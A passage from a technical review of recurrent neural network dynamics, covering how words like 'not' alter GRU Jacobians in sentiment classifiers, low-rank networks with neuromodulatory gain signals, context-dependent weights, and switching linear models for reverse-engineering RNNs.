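| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the best extended model recovers just over 90% of the GRU's gain over bag of words. On IMDb film reviews, the GRU barely improves on bag of words, and the extended model recovers about 60% of the LSTM's gain. The extended models' accuracy shows that a few context effects are enough for most of the task, but it is only indirect evidence about what the GRU does, because these models were trained on the reviews rather than on the GRU's responses.

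### From the response to words to the coupling between units

These measurements concern the input Jacobian, whereas a static low-rank prediction concerns the recurrent coupling. The two are closely related in a GRU. Differentiating its equations with respect to the input gives

$$B_t = (I-Z_t)D_t\bigl(V_h + W_hH_tV_r\bigr) + G_tV_z.$$

The same diagonal matrices appear in the coupling part of the recurrent Jacobian, so if "not" changes the gates and slopes enough to alter $B_t$, it will usually alter the coupling too. The two changes may differ in size because the coupling contains the recurrent matrices $W_z$, $W_r$ and $W_h$, whereas $B_t$ mostly contains input weights.

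The three-term formula allows a more specific inference. If the network responds linearly to each word, its next state is approximately its next state without input plus $B(h)x$. Differentiating this with respect to $h$ gives

$$J(h,x) \approx J(h,0) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}(A_p x)\,m_p^{\mathsf T}.$$

So if the formula held for all disturbances, the current word could change the recurrent Jacobian only by a matrix of rank at most three. This change would have the same row space for every word, and only its column space would vary. The Jacobian would therefore have the same effect on a disturbance perpendicular to the three vectors $m_p$, whichever word came next.

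However, the evidence for such a broad claim is thin. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the formula to states that follow modifiers, and these lie almost in a plane. The fit cannot determine how $B$ changes when a disturbance pushes the state in some other direction, and predictions about disturbances depend on this. A direct test would be to compute the recurrent Jacobian at the same state for many words and measure the rank of the differences.

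The units' slopes are another possible cause. In a plain tanh network, which has no gates, $B_t=D_tV$, so the slopes alone can change the response to a word. Suppose "good" adds equally to the inputs of two units, and the score is the activity of unit 1 minus that of unit 2. With slopes of 1 and 0.2, a small input raises the score by 0.8 times its size. If "not" has moved the units so that the slopes are 0.2 and 1, the same input lowers the score by the same amount.

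Comparing architectures suggests that gates matter but doesn't prove it. An LSTM and a network with only an update gate processed modifiers much as the GRU did. The plain network had no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling the words barely affected it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the plain network was just hard to train, because it could in principle use the same mechanism. Recalculating $B_t$ with averaged gates, as suggested earlier for the coupling part, would show how much of the change the gates cause.

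### Removing directions from the trained GRU

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether the network depends on these directions. They ran the trained Yelp GRU and removed the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every step. The network still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect on the example reviews. On the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

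Removing three random directions is a fairly weak control, because they usually contain little of a large network's activity. Removing directions with as much activity as the modifier subspace would be a stricter control. The selective loss of context effects is still good evidence that the network uses the subspace for context.

Training placed the network's starting state for each review far from the line, where it acts like the word "extremely" and makes the first words of the review count for more. In a smaller intervention, removing this state's component in the two-dimensional modifier subspace lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing its components along two random directions had no effect.

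The last words of a review also have a larger effect on the score, but for a different reason. A word first moves the score by more than its lasting effect, and the excess takes about 50 steps to disappear. Two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with decay times of about 7 and 20 words, produce most of this excess, and removing these modes reduced or eliminated the excess. Adding 50 blank inputs to the end of every review gave the excess time to fade, and the network then classified 20 fewer test reviews correctly.

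All these interventions remove part of the state and measure the effect on the score or accuracy, which only weakly indicates how disturbances spread. The directions were also chosen using states the network reached while reading real words, so the results do not show that the directions could have been found from the weights alone.

### Low-rank weights scaled by a signal

Could a network have changing connections and still confine disturbances to directions known in advance? It can if the gates multiply the components of a low-rank matrix instead of the units. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, built such a network as a model of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change the strength of connections in the brain. Its recurrent weights are

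$$W(t) = M\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(s(t)\bigr)\,N^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each of the $r$ entries of $s(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales one rank-one component of the matrix. A second, smaller recurrent network computes $s(t)$ from the input, usually on a slower time scale than the main network.

The weights act outside the nonlinearity, and all units share one leak. In discrete steps, with $\beta = 1-\alpha$, the main network follows

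$$h_t = \beta h_{t-1} + \alpha\bigl(M\,\mathrm{diag}(s_t)\,N^{\mathsf T}\phi(h_{t-1}) + Vx_t\bigr).$$

As with fixed weights outside $\phi$, everything that the recurrent weights add begins with $M$. If two copies receive the same input but their states differ by $\Delta_t$, then after $k$ steps

$$\Delta_{t+k} = \beta^k\Delta_t + M c_k$$

for some list $c_k$ of $r$ numbers. This holds for disturbances of any size and any sequence of signals, even if the disturbance itself changes the signals. The static prediction about where a disturbance can spread therefore survives in full. The signals determine only how strongly it spreads along each column of $M$. In a GRU, by contrast, the gates rescale the units separately and so turn the column space.

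A simplified case shows what the signals can do. Suppose the network is linear, receives no input, and has $M=N$ with perpendicular columns of length 1. The activity $y_k$ along column $k$ then follows

$$y_k(t) = y_k(0)\exp\left(-\int_0^t\frac{1-s_k(t')}{\tau}\,dt'\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant of the units. With $\tau=10$, activity along a column falls to 37% in 10 time units if its signal is 0, but takes 100 if the signal is 0.9. Fixed weights would give each column one decay time for good. Costacurta and colleagues point out that the signal works much like an LSTM's forget gate, except that it controls a pattern across many units instead of a single cell.

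The signal $s(t)$ also lets a rank-one linear network produce outputs that are impossible with fixed weights, which without input allow only exponential growth or decay along $m$. For example, if $\tau=10$, producing a straight ramp whose height above its baseline doubles in 100 time units requires $s(t)\,(n\cdot m)$ to fall from 1.10 to 1.05. Costacurta and colleagues derived the general formula for the required signal, and the signals in their trained rank-one network closely matched it.

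They then tested rank-three networks with tanh units on a timing task. The network had to measure the interval between two cues and, after a third cue, produce a ramp of the same duration. They trained ten signal-scaled, ten plain and ten LSTM networks on four intervals. The three types had roughly equal numbers of parameters, but the signal-scaled networks had 100 units in the main part and five in the controlling part, while the LSTMs had only 15 units in all. All three types learned the trained intervals, but the signal-scaled networks consistently had lower errors on shorter and longer ones. The example they show of a low-rank network with fixed weights failed to reproduce the new intervals.

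They also held each of the three signals near its initial value, one at a time. Performance fell each time, and with the third signal fixed, the network could no longer adjust the slope of the ramp properly. This isolates the changing coupling as a cause more directly than the sentiment experiments do, because the intervention stops a signal from varying without changing $M$ or $N$.

In another test, the networks learned three tasks in which they reported an angle, or its opposite, immediately or from memory. To teach the signal-scaled networks a fourth task, Costacurta and colleagues froze the main part and retrained only the small controlling network. These networks did about as well as the retrained plain networks and LSTMs, and considerably better than low-rank networks with fixed recurrent weights and retrained input weights. The same three pairs of directions were therefore enough for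 the fourth task when their strengths could change.

In the last test, a network had to read an index and then report the number at that position in a list of 25. Signal-scaled networks and LSTMs succeeded, while plain and low-rank networks with fixed weights largely failed. In this test, the main network also fed back into the controlling one, and some signals switched between 0 and 1 at times that depended on the requested position. But the network analysed most closely had rank 8 and 18 units, so confining disturbances to the column space of $M$ would exclude only slightly more than half of the dimensions.

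### Weights that depend on context

Signals can also scale single connections. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, studied networks with the update

$$\tau\dot h = -h + \bigl[W\odot(\mathbf 1+\gamma_1 H\,\mathrm{diag}(c)H^{\mathsf T})\bigr]\tanh(h) + Vx + \gamma_2 Dc.$$

The vector $c$ has one entry per task, and $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones. The term with $\gamma_1$ rescales the connections, and the term with $\gamma_2$ adds the context as an ordinary input.

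Although the modulation matrix $H\,\mathrm{diag}(c)H^{\mathsf T}$ has low rank, the resulting weights need not. If only task $k$ is active, with $c_k=1$, the recurrent weights are

$$W + \gamma_1\,\mathrm{diag}(\eta_k)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$th column of $H$. The added term scales the rows and columns of $W$, much as a GRU's update and reset gates do. Its rank is the same as that of $W$ unless $\eta_k$ contains zeros, and Vedovati and Ching trained $W$ without restricting its rank.

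If $W=MN^{\mathsf T}$ did have rank $r$, a weaker static prediction would hold. With four tasks, a disturbance could spread only along the columns of $M$ and four rescaled copies of them. It would therefore stay within at most $5r$ dimensions (10 for rank 2), even if the context changed during a trial. This limit exists because the network can combine only four fixed scaling patterns, whereas a GRU's gates can take a new pattern at every step.

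In the experiments, the networks had to remember a point on a circle and give a response that depended on the task. To learn the same number of tasks, networks that received the context only as an added input needed up to six times as many units as networks that rescaled their connections. An added input can also change the effective coupling by changing the slopes of tanh, but it did so less efficiently in this test.

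The two mechanisms also changed the activity differently. During the memory period, the states for different points formed a ring. Adding an input shifted the ring from one task to another, while rescaling the connections rotated it. In a comparison of 150 independently trained networks, those with both mechanisms were the least sensitive to noise in the context signal.

A more flexible model generates all the low-rank weights from the context. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, trained one network to produce the factors of another:

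$$W(c) = M(c)\,N(c)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The vector $c$ is learned from recorded activity and fixed within a trial, so the weights are constant during each trial and the predictions for ungated networks apply. Because both factors can change completely between trials, the weights in different trials need not share any direction. The model can therefore represent contexts that use different directions, which neither fixed weights nor $M\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,N^{\mathsf T}$ can do at the same rank.

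Jamkhandi and colleagues first fitted the model to a simulated 200-unit network with rank-five weights, driven by inputs such as sine waves and ramps. A version of the model restricted to rank five transferred much better between similar inputs than a full-rank version. In another test, on a network trained on a memory task, the model reproduced the network's activity with an $R^2$ of 0.94 and recovered a similar arrangement of resting states.

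But a model of this kind can make a change in input look like a change in connections. When Jamkhandi and colleagues drove the simulated network with faster sine waves, the eigenvalues of the fitted weights spread out along the imaginary axis, which corresponds to faster oscillation, even though the simulated network's stored weights had not changed. The fitted network has no term for external input, so its weights must account for the effect of the sine wave. So a difference in fitted weights between contexts is not enough to show that the effective connectivity changed.

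### Switching between linear models

Another option is to accept that one linear approximation is not enough and use several. The usual method is to train a network, find its resting states numerically, and approximate the network around whichever of them is nearest. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, instead trained the approximation together with the network. Their linear model has its own state $a_t$ and follows

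$$a_t - e_t = J(e_t,x^*)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + B(e_t,x^*)\,(x_t-x^*), \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

A small additional network $E$ computes the point $e_t$ around which to linearise. The matrices $J$ and $B$ come from the recurrent network's weights, and $x^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. Training penalises points $e_t$ that are not close to resting states and differences between $a_t$ and the recurrent network's state. Unlike a model with fixed linear weights, this model can respond differently to the same input in different parts of the state space.

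One test used a 100-unit GRU that had to store the last nonzero input, −1 or 1, on each of three channels. The usual method had an average relative error of 0.29, even when restarted from the true state at every step. The new model had an error of 0.036 over whole trials without these restarts. It switched between eight clusters of points, one for each possible memory. At each cluster, the leading modes responded only to inputs that would change the stored memory. With −1, 1 and −1 stored, for instance, they responded to 1 on the first channel but not to −1.

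Joint training changed the GRU's solution, so these results do not describe an ordinary GRU. A GRU trained in the usual way had stable resting states for the eight memories and unstable ones between them. In the jointly trained GRU, the eight states were only marginally stable. Smith and colleagues saw the same change when they began joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The experiment shows only that a GRU can learn to work in a way that a few linear models describe well.

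The model also cannot represent an input that opens a gate and changes the coupling at the same step, because it calculates $J$ at the reference input. The input can change the coupling only at later steps, by moving the state to where $E$ gives a different point. This limitation matters less in the memory task, because Smith and colleagues coded its inputs so that the network would not need to respond to them nonlinearly. It would matter more for the Yelp GRU, where "not" changes the response to words at states away from the line attractor. A model that linearises only at resting states would probably fail to capture much of that change.

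A trained network with gates can sometimes do its task with nearly constant coupling, so a single linear model is enough to describe it. Smith and colleagues also used a 100-unit GRU to model recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The GRU started each of the 2,296 trials from a state inferred for that trial. Although the chosen points varied slightly, the Jacobian had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, and the linear model closely followed the GRU. Joint training had not changed the resting states much here.
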